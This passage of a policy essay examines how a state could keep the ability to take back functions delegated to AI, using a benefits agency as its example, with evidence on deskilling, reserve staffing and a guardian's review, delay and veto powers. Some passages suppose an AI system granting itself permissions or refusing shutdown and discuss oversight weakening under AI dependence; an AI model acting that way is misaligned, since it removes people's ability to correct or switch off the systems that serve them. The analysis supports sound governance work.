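How often those people need to practise depends on how quickly skill fades. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In late 2021, four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI that helps doctors spot growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

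In a study summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), nineteen doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies carried out 795 without AI before it was introduced and 648 without it afterwards. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. After adjustment for factors such as the patient's age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31 per cent lower.

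The study did not assign doctors or periods at random, and the patients in the two periods differed in some respects. It also did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop was not statistically significant. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats deskilling as unresolved, because little supports the Polish result apart from experience in aviation and some minor studies, many of which show only correlations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

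A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjustment, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

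The Norwegian result deserves somewhat more weight because each doctor served as their own control and the trial compared more than twice as many unaided examinations. But it does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval ran from 24 per cent lower odds to 12 per cent higher odds, and some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase.

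Doctors in both countries kept performing colonoscopies while AI pointed things out on the screen, but a caseworker whose claims all go to an AI system stops practising. Pilots may be a closer comparison, since an autopilot takes over the flying. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flight practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Other research they cite found that pilots who relied on automation retained their control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Casework is almost entirely thinking, so the skills it requires may be among those that fade faster.

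### Office work

Evidence from desk work is newer and mostly covers short periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant that already had the solutions, and another group worked without it. Both groups then did three more problems without the assistant. The group that had used it solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent in the other group. The method of excluding weak participants may have exaggerated the gap. A second trial corrected this and found a smaller gap, 71 against 77 per cent.

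The loss was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. People don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, and Liu and colleagues found that they also gave up more often after losing the assistant, which suggests that part of the effect was reduced effort. The finding is still relevant to the benefits agency, because a recommendation on every claim is a ready-made answer.

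Less controlled studies fit this pattern. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. However, weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) reports interviews with recruiters who used generative AI. Some, especially junior ones, had come to fear parts of the job or feel unable to do them, while others had used AI to learn new skills.

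There is little data on whether public sector workers lose skills when they use AI. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of the public sector workers in a multi-country sample had used AI at work, but it covers use and attitudes rather than skill loss. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) warns that caseworkers could lose skills if they hand critical tasks to an AI assistant, but it does not measure whether they do. For now, the claim that caseworkers lose skills rests on comparisons with other jobs. Those comparisons make it plausible enough to justify keeping a reserve of trained staff, but they don't establish whether a caseworker can go three months or three years without practice.

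### Officials who approve the machine's recommendations

Officials who check an AI system's work may stay in practice by doing so, but only if they really check it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* calls it "nominal oversight" when a person is formally assigned to review a system's output but lacks the capacity or authority to contest it.

There is little direct evidence on officials, but research on other users of automated aids is discouraging. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review that found people miss problems an aid fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. Experts made the same mistakes, and neither training nor instructions prevented them.

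The heavy caseload and low error rate at the benefits agency would make checking even harder. If the AI system gets 2 per cent of claims wrong, an official who handles 90 claims a day will see, on average, fewer than two wrong recommendations a day. An official who approved everything unread would be right 98 per cent of the time, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to object.

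The agency can measure how often officials catch wrong recommendations by planting some. It could put 500 into the officials' queues over a year, ten for each official, and count how many they reject. That sample would be enough to estimate the overall detection rate to within about four or five percentage points. The agency would have to withdraw the planted cases before anyone wrote to a claimant. A guardian could ask for the detection rate every year, along with the results of the drills.

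A better AI system could make this problem worse. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses an automated checker alongside human reviewers and decides how much practice to pay for. As the checker improves, extra human skill catches fewer additional errors while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their illustration, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3 per cent of errors in normal operation but 21.5 per cent when the checker first fails. The organisation with the worst checker detects 86.8 per cent in normal operation and 75 per cent when its checker first fails.

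These figures come from a model with chosen values, and the gap narrows to six points within ten periods as the first organisation retrains its staff. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because it is cheaper. Since the loss can happen without carelessness, there is good reason for an outside body to set the minimum. In the same model, requiring organisations to detect at least half of all errors during any failure raises costs by about 15 per cent for the one with the best checker and adds nothing for those with weaker ones.

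### When nobody learns to question the system

Even if the agency kept its 100 caseworkers in perfect practice, it could still suffer what *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* calls "capacity dissolution", in which people stop learning how to recognise what they have delegated, judge whether the delegation is legitimate, and step in when it goes wrong. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary deskilling, such as losing the ability to do long division, which usually does little harm. Capacity dissolution would not show up in a headcount, and it can happen while the AI system performs well, specialists keep their skills and claimants have a formal right of appeal.

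People learn to question a system by handling exceptions, hearing objections and explaining decisions to those affected. Each successful delegation gives them fewer chances to do this, and because the results remain good, managers have a reason to delegate more. The lack of skill becomes apparent only when someone has to explain, repair or refuse the system, and by then few people have practised doing so. At the benefits agency, the appeals panel might see so few cases that its members never learn to spot a bad rule, and policy staff who have never handled a claim might not know which rules cause hardship.

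This argument is conceptual, with no measurements behind it, and is easy to overstate because AI can also teach people, translate for them and help claimants understand a decision they would once have accepted without question. But the argument suggests the agency should spread its reserve beyond the caseworkers. Policy officials and members of the appeals panel could each decide a few claims a year. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* recommends giving newcomers hard cases, giving experienced staff time to review borderline ones, and recording where human judgment corrected the system.

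### Ways of keeping people in practice

The simplest method is to reserve a share of live claims for people to decide. A hundred full-time caseworkers would decide 100,000 claims a year, a tenth of the total. The claims should be a random sample, because staff who saw only the unusual ones that an AI system referred to them would lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like. The agency would also need to keep recruiting. If ten of the 100 caseworkers left each year, five experienced colleagues could train the ten replacements in six months.

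A cheaper option is rotation, in which the agency would give 100 trained people other jobs and bring them back to casework at regular intervals. Nuclear and aviation regulators already set minimum amounts of practice, as Gan and Gan describe. An American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the preceding 90 days. In seven eight-hour shifts a quarter, a caseworker could decide about 34 claims, or 136 a year. Nobody has shown that this is the right amount for casework, but it is a reasonable starting point until drills produce better evidence.

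A reserve corps would consist of former caseworkers who return to the agency for, say, five days a year. It would cost the least of the options but also provide the least practice. Some members would also be unavailable in an emergency because they have other jobs.

The table compares the three methods for 100 people, using the wage of £40,000 and the earlier error rates of 5 per cent for caseworkers and 2 per cent for AI. The wages cover only the time spent on claims, so a retainer for the reserve corps would be extra.

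| Method | Claims decided by people each year | Wages for that time | Extra wrong decisions if nobody checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time share of live claims | 100,000 | £4 million | 3,000 |
| Rotation, 28 shifts a year | 13,600 | £540,000 | 400 |
| Reserve corps, five days a year | 2,300 | £90,000 | 70 |

Old files are easy to reuse for practice and would avoid any risk to claimants. According to Gan and Gan, medical training that combined simulation with deliberate practice has worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills, though designed exercises may not cover the full range of real cases. Old files also can't give caseworkers practice in talking to a distressed claimant or finding out about a second job that the claimant forgot to mention. Rotation on live claims with some simulated practice would probably suit the benefits agency best, with a core of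 perhaps 20 full-time caseworkers to keep the manual current and train newcomers.

Whichever method the agency chose, somebody would have to count how often staff practice. Gan and Gan report that the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, a government auditor found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so. A guardian should ask for the number of people who decided at least 34 claims without AI in the last quarter, and check some of the names against the case files.

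### Paying people to do worse work

The agency would pay 100 people £4 million a year to do a job that the machine does better, and a finance minister could object to that. The money is insurance in case the agency ever has to take the job back. It is about a tenth of the £38 million that the agency saves on salaries, and rotation would cost far less.

Whether a larger reserve of caseworkers is worth the money depends on how often the agency would need it. Suppose the AI system were lost once in 50 years. In the two years after the loss, an agency that had kept 100 caseworkers and rebuilt to 300 could decide about 500,000 urgent claims, while one that had kept 10 could decide about 200,000. The extra 90 people would cost £3.6 million a year, or £180 million over the 50 years, which is £600 for each extra urgent claim decided. A decision is probably worth more than that to a family with no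 other income. If the loss came only once in 500 years, each extra claim decided would cost £6,000, and the minister would have a strong case on welfare grounds alone for a smaller reserve. A guardian with a self-government mandate would still want a reserve, because without it parliament could not remove a system that worked well but served a policy voters had rejected.

Claimants whose cases go to people have a more personal objection, which is that they did not volunteer to face a 5 per cent chance of a wrong decision instead of 2 per cent. The agency can largely remove this disadvantage as it would in a drill, by having a second caseworker check every claim on which the first one and the AI system disagree. If the first caseworker and the AI system made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 7 per cent of claims, which is roughly 7,000 a year in the full-time share,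 or the work of seven caseworkers. Both would be wrong on only one claim in a thousand, so these claimants could end up with fewer errors than everyone else. In practice, both would often get the same confusing claims wrong, so the benefit would be smaller.

Claimants whose cases go to caseworkers would still wait longer. The agency could exempt urgent claims and choose at random from the rest, so that the same people did not always face the delay. It could also invite volunteers, since some claimants would prefer a human decision, but volunteers alone would not give caseworkers a typical mix of claims.

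The last objection is that the agency might preserve the wrong skills. The benefit rules will have changed in ten years, and a reserve trained on today's would be of little use. Some skills can lapse without harm, such as calculating an award by hand when ordinary software can do it. The reserve should practise with whatever non-AI tools it would have in an emergency. The skills worth keeping are weighing conflicting evidence, recognising when a rule does not fit a case, and explaining the result to the claimant. For some functions, such as stopping a cyberattack within seconds, people could not replace the machine however much they practised. A human reserve for those functions would waste money, and the state would do better to keep a second, independent system and enough experts to judge both.

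Live claims deal with much of this problem because they change when the rules do. They would also provide an early warning if a parliament used to AI passed benefit rules too intricate for anyone to apply by hand, such as an award recalculated daily from a hundred data sources. The caseworkers in the reserve would find within weeks that they could no longer decide a claim in an hour and a half, and the guardian could tell parliament while the rules were still easy to simplify.

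## Review, delay and veto

An audit can show that the benefits agency is about to cede control, but the guardian's powers determine whether anyone can stop it. Guardians in Israel and Hungary had stronger powers than the Welsh commissioner has. Neither could veto a law, and a guardian with that power exists only in proposals.

### Review

Israel offers the best model for reviewing legislation. Its parliament, the Knesset, had a Commission for Future Generations from 2001 to 2006, and the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016) includes a translation of the law that established it. The parliament's secretariat had to send every bill to the commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, and committees had to send him any non-confidential regulations that needed their approval. He then picked out the bills and regulations that might significantly affect later generations in any of twelve fields,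 including technology, health and the economy.

A committee working on one of these bills had to invite Shoham to its debate and give him reasonable time to collect data and write an opinion. The bill then went to the full parliament with a summary of his opinion attached.

This procedure would suit a bill on automated benefit decisions. A guardian who saw the bill early could ask for a sentence allowing the agency to return to human decisions, before anyone had a reason to oppose adding it.

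Shoham could also demand documents from any body that the state's auditor inspected, including ministries, local councils and state enterprises. A minister could withhold information that might endanger state security, foreign relations or public safety, but had to release any part that was safe to disclose. The Knesset paper's list of inspected bodies leaves out anyone who manages state property under a contract, so Shoham probably could not have demanded documents from a private AI supplier. A guardian today would need every AI contract to give it access to the supplier's records.

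The Israeli procedure covered only bills and regulations, so a guardian would still need the triggers based on caseloads and staff to detect when an agency automates through a contract or an internal instruction.

Review is easy to set aside. The Israeli parliament could read the opinion and pass the bill anyway, and a Welsh public body can decline a recommendation if it publishes its reasons. Hungary now has a similar rule for its ombudsman for future generations, who is a deputy in the ombudsman's office. The Hungarian Parliament's *Act CXI of 2011* (2011) requires the chief ombudsman to carry out the deputy's proposals for investigations or referrals to the Constitutional Court, or explain the refusal in the annual report to Parliament. An explanation that arrives up to a year later would be little use to a guardian trying to stop 950 redundancies. The agency should have to reply before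 it acts, perhaps within three months of receiving the guardian's opinion.

### Delay in Israel and Hungary

The right to reasonable time implied a power of delay that the Israeli law did not mention. *The Four-Branches Model of Government* (Tremmel, 2021) quotes Shoham's description of that right as "an implied authority to create a delay". The power mattered most for bills connected with the state budget, because the Israeli parliament must dissolve itself and call elections if it fails to pass a budget.

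The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD) considers delay perhaps the commission's most significant power, and reports Shoham's warning that a commissioner who used it risked antagonism. According to NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*, the World Future Council went further and argued that the commission had an informal veto over law-making.

The strength of a power like this depends on the time of year. In budget season, a guardian could use it to block the benefits agency's £38 million saving, but only by also holding up the money for schools and pensions. At other times, the government could just wait. A fixed period that applied only to the delegation would be fairer to the government and more useful to the guardian.

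Hungary's first ombudsman for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, held office from 2008 to 2011 and had a narrower remit but stronger powers. He had to investigate properly made complaints about environmental harm, and the government had to consult his office on any draft bill that might affect the environment. He could also enter property, join or start certain court cases, and halt enforcement of an official decision that would severely damage the environment.

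By Fülöp's own account, which Tremmel quotes, the office prevented a 50-megawatt power plant at Szerencs, near the Tokaj wine region, and stopped the defence ministry from putting a radar on a hill above the city of Pécs. Read admires the Hungarian office but thinks it had too little power, because it had no power over most new laws that could harm later generations. This is less of a weakness for automation, because agencies make most decisions to automate. A power to halt official decisions would therefore cover a contract or a round of redundancies that no parliament had voted on.

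The Szerencs plant would have burned biomass, a renewable fuel. Tremmel doubts that anyone could determine scientifically whether future Hungarians would benefit more from renewable energy or from an unspoiled landscape. A guardian will often face choices like this, and a mistaken delay does less damage than a mistaken veto.

### A delay that legislators can demand

A parliament could also let some of its own members delay bills. In *Constitutional Experiments*, the philosopher Ekeli (2009) proposed that one third of legislators should be able to delay a bill until after the next election, or demand a referendum on it one to two years later, if they believed it could seriously harm later generations. In either case, the majority would eventually prevail if it kept the voters' support.

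The minority would first have to make a plausible case that the bill could do serious harm. Those who disagreed would then bear the burden of proof, and perhaps a tenth of the legislators could ask a constitutional court to refuse the delay.

An opposition party could use this to obstruct bills it dislikes for other reasons. Ekeli replies that having to make a public case would discourage this, that voters would punish flagrant abuse, and that even an insincere demand might lead to a useful debate. That is plausible for a motorway bill but less convincing for AI, because a competent lawyer could describe almost any automation as a lasting danger. A reversibility audit would be a better test. The minority could demand a delay only if the auditor had not found the delegation reversible.

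The length of Ekeli's delay also depends on the electoral calendar rather than on how long it takes to learn something. Delaying a bill to automate the benefits agency would cost about £9.5 million in lost savings if parliament considered it three months before an election, and about £152 million if parliament considered it just after an election in a country that votes every four years. Governments would learn to introduce such bills shortly before elections.

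Ekeli makes a similar criticism of the political scientist Tine Stein, who proposed an ecological council that could delay environmentally harmful laws. Stein did not specify how long the council could delay a law. Its members would serve single nine-year terms to keep them independent, but the legislature would elect them. Ekeli therefore expects the parties to reproduce their own divisions in the council. Appointing a guardian raises the same problem, and the more power the guardian has, the harder parties will try to control the appointment.

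### What a delay is worth

A calculation shows when delay helps. Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it will prove harmful in the second. The harm would be 100 if the government cannot undo the delegation, and 15 if it can. A government that waits through the first period loses that period's benefit of 10 but finds out whether the system is harmful, and adopts it only if it is safe.

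| Choice | First period | Second period if safe (80%) | Second period if harmful (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate irreversibly now | 10 | 10 | −100 | −2 |
| Wait, learn, and delegate only if safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Delegate reversibly now | 10 | 10 | −15 | 15 |

The expected total for irreversible delegation, for example, is

$$10 + 0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 100 = -2$$

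Waiting is therefore better than irreversible delegation, by 10. The comparison follows Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, which Claude Henry set out separately in 1974.

The advantage of waiting comes entirely from what the government learns. Suppose it waits but learns nothing, and the only system on offer is still irreversible. If it then delegates anyway, the expected total is −12. If it refuses, the total is 0, which is better than −2 but no better than refusing at the start.

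A poor test is not much better. If a trial detected 60 per cent of harmful systems and never raised a false alarm, the expected total from waiting would fall from 8 to 0. A guardian that asks for a delay should therefore have to say what it expects to learn and how.

Irreversible delegation would be better than waiting if the benefit in the first period were larger than 20 and everything else stayed the same. This is because the government avoids an expected harm of 20 by waiting, which is a 20 per cent chance of losing 100. The first-period benefit of the system that sorts emergency calls could well be larger than 20.

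Reversible delegation has the highest expected total, 7 more than waiting, so the government could spend up to 7 on keeping the delegation reversible before waiting became the better choice. If each period were a year and the benefit of 10 stood for the agency's £38 million in savings, 7 would be almost £27 million. Keeping 100 full-time caseworkers for two years would cost £8 million.

In practice, nobody will know that the chance of harm is 20 per cent. But the ranking suggests that a guardian who can delay delegations should use that power mainly to make them reversible, not to keep AI out of government.

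### Holding up the redundancies instead of the software

A guardian could do this by delaying only the steps that are hard to undo. The benefits agency could start using its AI system straight away, but for six months it could not dismiss caseworkers, delete old case files, shut down its existing software or give the supplier sole control of the off switch.

Delaying the whole project by six months would lead to about 15,000 extra wrong decisions for claimants, at the earlier error rates. Delaying only the redundancies would avoid those errors. The agency would still lose £19 million in savings, but it would have 1,000 people available to check the system's work, which would be its best chance to find out how good the system is.

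The power would need firm limits. The guardian could have six months to decide, with one extension of three months if a named test had not finished. If it had not decided by then, the agency could go ahead. Without that rule, a small office with too many cases could stop automation by falling behind. The agency should also be able to ask a court to lift a delay if the guardian could not say what it was waiting to learn.

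Another drawback of delaying the software itself is that caseworkers can open a chatbot in a browser while they wait for the official system. Many public-sector employees already use AI at work, and a guardian's order to the agency might not change what they do. If a third of the caseworkers pasted their claims into a chatbot, it would influence about 167,000 decisions in six months without anyone testing it, recording its answers or checking where the claimants' data went.

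Informal use of AI would also distort the evidence. The guardian might think it was comparing AI with unaided caseworkers when many of them were already relying on AI. Some caseworkers might get out of practice before the official system arrived, and managers could then argue that there were few skills left to protect.

A ban would probably make this use harder to detect. It would be more sensible to let staff use an approved tool during the delay for limited tasks, such as summarising long letters, and to keep a log. The agency could tell the guardian each month how many claims the tool had been used on. If the number rose quickly, the guardian would know that delegation was going ahead without a decision and could bring its review forward.

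### Functions that no government should delegate

A veto makes the most sense for delegations that would be wrong or dangerous no matter how well the government prepared. Several works have tried to list them.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* places a decision in its Non-Delegable Core if it determines fundamental rights, uses coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or calls for moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. A person must take part in making such a decision, and supervising from a distance or reviewing the result afterwards is not enough. The paper's examples are a bail decision, a referral to child protection and an individual welfare decision.

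If every welfare decision belonged in the core, the benefits agency could never automate its claims and would always need all 1,000 caseworkers. The paper leaves the exact boundary in each field to later work, which might exclude routine claims from the core. Until someone draws the boundary, a guardian could not apply the list to the case it would meet most often.

The paper's argument is about responsibility, not accuracy. An AI system cannot resign or be punished, so someone else has to answer for what it does. The paper does not hold the people who wrote the rules responsible, because they could not have foreseen the decisions in question. It also rejects using a second AI system to check the first, since that only adds a step before responsibility reaches a person. The paper accepts that AI can be more consistent than officials and easier to challenge, but argues that this does not settle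 who is responsible for the decision.

The argument for having a person present at each decision is persuasive for decisions such as whether to take a child from its parents, but less clear for routine claims. A minister who chose the system could answer for all its decisions, as ministers already do for officials they have never met. The paper cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government gradually removed human review from automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts were unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The case shows how hard responsibility can be to trace, but a law naming the responsible official beforehand might have helped as much as human review of every notice.

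In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) propose keeping three powers from AI: making decisions that are very hard to reverse, directly controlling critical resources, and expanding its own abilities or permissions without outside approval. Their examples of hard-to-reverse decisions include using force, shutting down critical infrastructure and selling off large financial holdings. Critical resources include weapons, energy controls, capital accounts and privileged passwords.

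Small risks also add up. If each of a million decisions a year had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss that year would be about 63 per cent. A list based on how dangerous a single decision looks could therefore miss a system that makes a great many low-risk decisions.

Both lists cover armed force. They differ most on benefit claims. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* treats these as a candidate for its core, while Shu and Wei would probably allow them to be delegated where an appeal can correct mistakes. Only Shu and Wei cover an AI system that extends its own permissions. For a guardian concerned with self-government, the other list's omission of this matters more than the difference over benefit claims, because an AI system that could grant itself access or refuse a shutdown could prevent people from taking back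 any other function.

Neither list includes a test of whether trained people could still do the work. A guardian's list could be shorter than both, covering final decisions to use lethal force, final decisions on how much the state taxes and spends, and control over the permissions and off switches of other AI systems. It should also include the rules for elections and the guardian's own powers, since voters need both in order to change their minds later. Everything else could depend on the audit. Only Parliament should write or change the list, so that a guardian could not add to its own powers.

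### Who may overrule an elected majority

Read would give a citizens' jury a veto over new laws. The jury might have twelve members, chosen by lot, who would train for almost a year and serve a single term of around five to eight years. They could block all or part of a bill, possibly only after a few members of the upper house had flagged it. The Supreme Court could intervene if they exceeded their remit or broke their procedures, but neither Parliament nor the British courts could overturn their judgment on the merits.

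Tremmel thinks a power like this is incompatible with democracy. In this view, an unelected office for future generations should propose laws, but it is legitimate only if it cannot stop the legislature from making them. Tremmel also opposes a power of delay, because political systems already have many bodies that can block a decision, and problems such as climate change need faster action.

A right to propose laws would be useful for general rules. The guardian could propose a bill requiring every automated agency to keep a reserve of trained staff, and parliament would have to consider it. But Tremmel accepts that most such proposals would probably fail in committee. Even a successful bill would take months, too slow to stop a contract that an agency can sign in an afternoon.

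Read answers the democratic objection by pointing out that future people can do nothing if they disagree with our decisions. Tremmel notes that most scholars accept constitutional courts, whose unelected judges can strike down laws. Being unelected therefore can't be the whole problem. But judges apply a written text, while Read's guardians would have to decide for themselves what people a century from now will need. A veto would be closer to what judges do if it depended on an auditor's published finding that a delegation was irreversible in practice.

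The democratic objection to a veto is much weaker when the guardian blocks an agency's decision than when it blocks a law. When an agency signs a contract or dismisses its caseworkers, parliament has usually not voted on the matter. A guardian who stopped the contract would be overruling an official, and parliament could still decide the question itself. If parliament had seen the audit and then passed a law specifically authorising the delegation, the guardian should be able to delay the delegation but not block it.

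Parliament would therefore need the power to override the veto. Where the government has a secure majority, ministers could win an override vote within a day, and the veto would be little more than a brief, publicized delay. A three-month waiting period between the audit's publication and the vote would at least give the opposition, the press and the caseworkers time to respond. Requiring a two-thirds majority would make the veto much stronger, but it would let a third of today's members, together with an unelected guardian, keep a useful system from the public for years. A simple majority is easier to defend for most functions. For the few functions on parliament's own list, the law could require two votes with an election between them.

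A referendum would be another way to settle a disputed veto. It would suit a question like whether AI should set the national budget, but not one about the benefits agency's software. A referendum gives the decision more legitimacy, but it may not give future people more weight, since only living people can vote. Tremmel cites German research in which the odds of supporting a significant increase in child benefits fell by about 4 per cent with each year of a person's age. Those benefits go to children who are already alive, and voters may care even less about people not yet born.

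Courts could check whether the guardian had stayed within its remit, considered the evidence and given its reasons. They would be less able to make a government act. In a report for Avosetta, a group of environmental lawyers, Hungary's ombudsman for future generations describes a Constitutional Court ruling that a provision of the country's climate law had to be amended. The government had proposed no amendment, and because nobody can enforce such a ruling, the provision would simply be deleted. Similarly, a court could strike down the benefits agency's contract but could not make the agency train caseworkers.

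A guardian will sometimes veto a system that would have done no harm. At the benefits agency, such a mistake would mean 30,000 more wrong decisions a year, so the agency should be able to submit a better plan at any time. Read expects governments to respond to a veto by removing the part the guardians objected to most and trying again. The agency might add a transition period to the contract and keep 100 caseworkers. The guardian would then have no grounds to refuse. Used this way, a veto would mostly make agencies bargain seriously before signing a contract.

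### Emergencies and defence

Ministers will ask for exemptions, sometimes for good reasons. A pandemic could triple the number of benefit claims in a month, or a hostile state could attack the power grid. A guardian who took six months to review the government's response would do harm.

But an emergency usually gives a government a reason to switch an AI system on, not to dismiss the staff who could do the work without it. The law could let a minister start using a system immediately by signing a public declaration, while the ban on redundancies and on deleting records stayed in force. The authorisation could lapse after 90 days unless the agency had sent the case to the guardian by then. This would give an agency that needed the system permanently three months to prepare the audit.

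Defence is harder to oversee because secrecy is often justified. Israel excluded defence and foreign affairs from its commissioner's remit. Hungary did not give its armed forces a similar exemption from environmental scrutiny, as the dispute over the radar at Pécs shows. A blanket exemption for defence would exclude the guardian from the decisions where a loss of control could be most dangerous.

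A few of the guardian's staff could instead hold security clearance and examine secret systems in private. The Israeli rule that a minister must release whatever is safe to release would be a good default. The guardian could publish its verdict without the details and report how many exemptions each ministry had claimed, so that parliament would notice if a ministry began claiming national security exemptions for ordinary systems such as payroll software.

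Some military systems, such as those that intercept incoming missiles, have to act too quickly for a person to approve each action. The guardian could accept these systems if commanders had decided in advance what the systems may fire at and could switch them off. A system that chose whom to attack or whether to start a conflict would be much harder to justify, because no later government could undo the result. Rivals may build such systems anyway, and a government that believed it would lose a war without one would probably override the guardian. The procedure would at least require it to do so openly and with parliament's consent.

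### Four cases

How much power the guardian needs depends on the function. A chatbot that explains which form to fill in can give wrong answers, but the agency can correct or withdraw it in a day. The guardian needs only a short form for such a chatbot, unless the agency plans to close its telephone lines and dismiss the staff who answer them.

For benefit decisions, the guardian would require an audit and delay the redundancies while it tested the system. In contract awards, an AI system that ranks bids could favour certain suppliers, including the company that supplied it. Albania has already given its virtual minister a role in public tenders. A government could have officials score one bid in twenty without seeing the AI's ranking, which would reveal some kinds of bias and keep the officials in practice.

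AI that advises on a budget or helps plan a military operation would need only review and sometimes a delay. The veto would apply to AI that makes the final decision. A bad budget does less permanent damage than a bad decision to attack because parliament can pass a new budget the next year, provided it still controls the budget process.

| Case | Review | Delay | Veto | Who can set a veto aside |
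|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information chatbot | Short form only | None | None | Does not apply |
| Benefit decisions | Reversibility audit before the agency signs a contract | Six months, on redundancies and other steps that are hard to undo | Only if the auditor finds the delegation irreversible in practice | Parliament, by simple majority three months after the audit appears |
| Contract awards | Audit, plus independent scoring of a sample of bids | Three months, on the same steps | Only if officials could no longer assess bids themselves | Parliament, by simple majority three months after the audit appears |
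| AI control of budgets or armed force | Full audit, with cleared staff for secret systems | Until the audit is complete, except in a declared emergency | Yes, if the system makes the final decision | Parliament, in two votes with an election between them, or voters in a referendum |

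## Whether the guardian would survive in a state that depends on AI

A power to delay or refuse a delegation is useful only while the state could manage without the AI system concerned. An AI-dependent state could not perform its basic functions if it lost its AI systems. No country appears to be that dependent yet, so nobody has seen how a guardian would fare in such a state.

Guardians can also fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Israel's parliament did not replace its commissioner when his term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post. Hungary's parliament reduced an independent ombudsman to a deputy, effective 2012, after the governing parties used a two-thirds majority to write a new constitution.

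In a state that depends on AI, a guardian could keep its office and legal powers but lose the ability to use them. Its information could come from the systems it is meant to check, and its own analysis could repeat their mistakes. A refusal could cause so much harm that the guardian could not use it. The government could also have less reason to listen, and the office could be too small for the work.

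### Information from the system under review

At present, a guardian can ask a caseworker how the benefits agency decides claims. After automation, AI agents might compile the statistics, summarise the complaints and draft the agency's answers to the guardian. If the system recorded some refused claims as withdrawn, even by mistake, its statistics would show too few refusals, and the guardian would have no other count to compare them with.

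*Gradual Disempowerment* makes the same argument about whole states, though it relies on reasoning rather than cases. AI decisions may become too complex for people to review properly, and any review may depend on more AI. Oversight boards could remain in place and still struggle to control the systems that carry out policy.

A small case from Wales comes fairly close. In October 2025 the Welsh Government announced that it would close Industry Wales, a company it owned that supported manufacturers. Officials had used Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, in the review that led to the closure, and a Senedd committee later criticised the process. A government spokesman told the Morning Star that Copilot had only transcribed interviews and grouped comments by theme, and that officials had done the detailed analysis.

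That is a modest use of AI, and nobody has shown that it distorted anything. But officials who read only the themes would miss an objection the software had put in the wrong group. People may have mattered more than the software. In evidence to the Senedd's *Public Accounts and Public Administration Committee* (2026), the company's chief executive, Jenifer Baxter, said the official in charge had called it "a review to close Industry Wales". The company's chair, Keith Ridgway, said nobody had discussed the findings with them.

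Ministers could one day order a similar review of the guardian. A legal right to see the original interviews and draft findings would protect the guardian against a careless summary and against a decision made before the review began.

### A second opinion that repeats the first

The guardian could obtain the agency's case files and analyse them with an AI model from a different company. That would be a useful check if the two models made different mistakes.

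Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models make the same mistakes. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, looking at cases in which two models were both wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so models that chose among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On average, they agreed 60 per cent of the time. In another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten possible answers, two models that were both wrong agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

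Models from the same company tended to share more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to almost every question that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. They also cite a 2025 study by Goel and others, which found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Buying from another supplier may therefore become a weaker safeguard as models improve.

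Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between models, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell exactly together. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training hardly changed the result.

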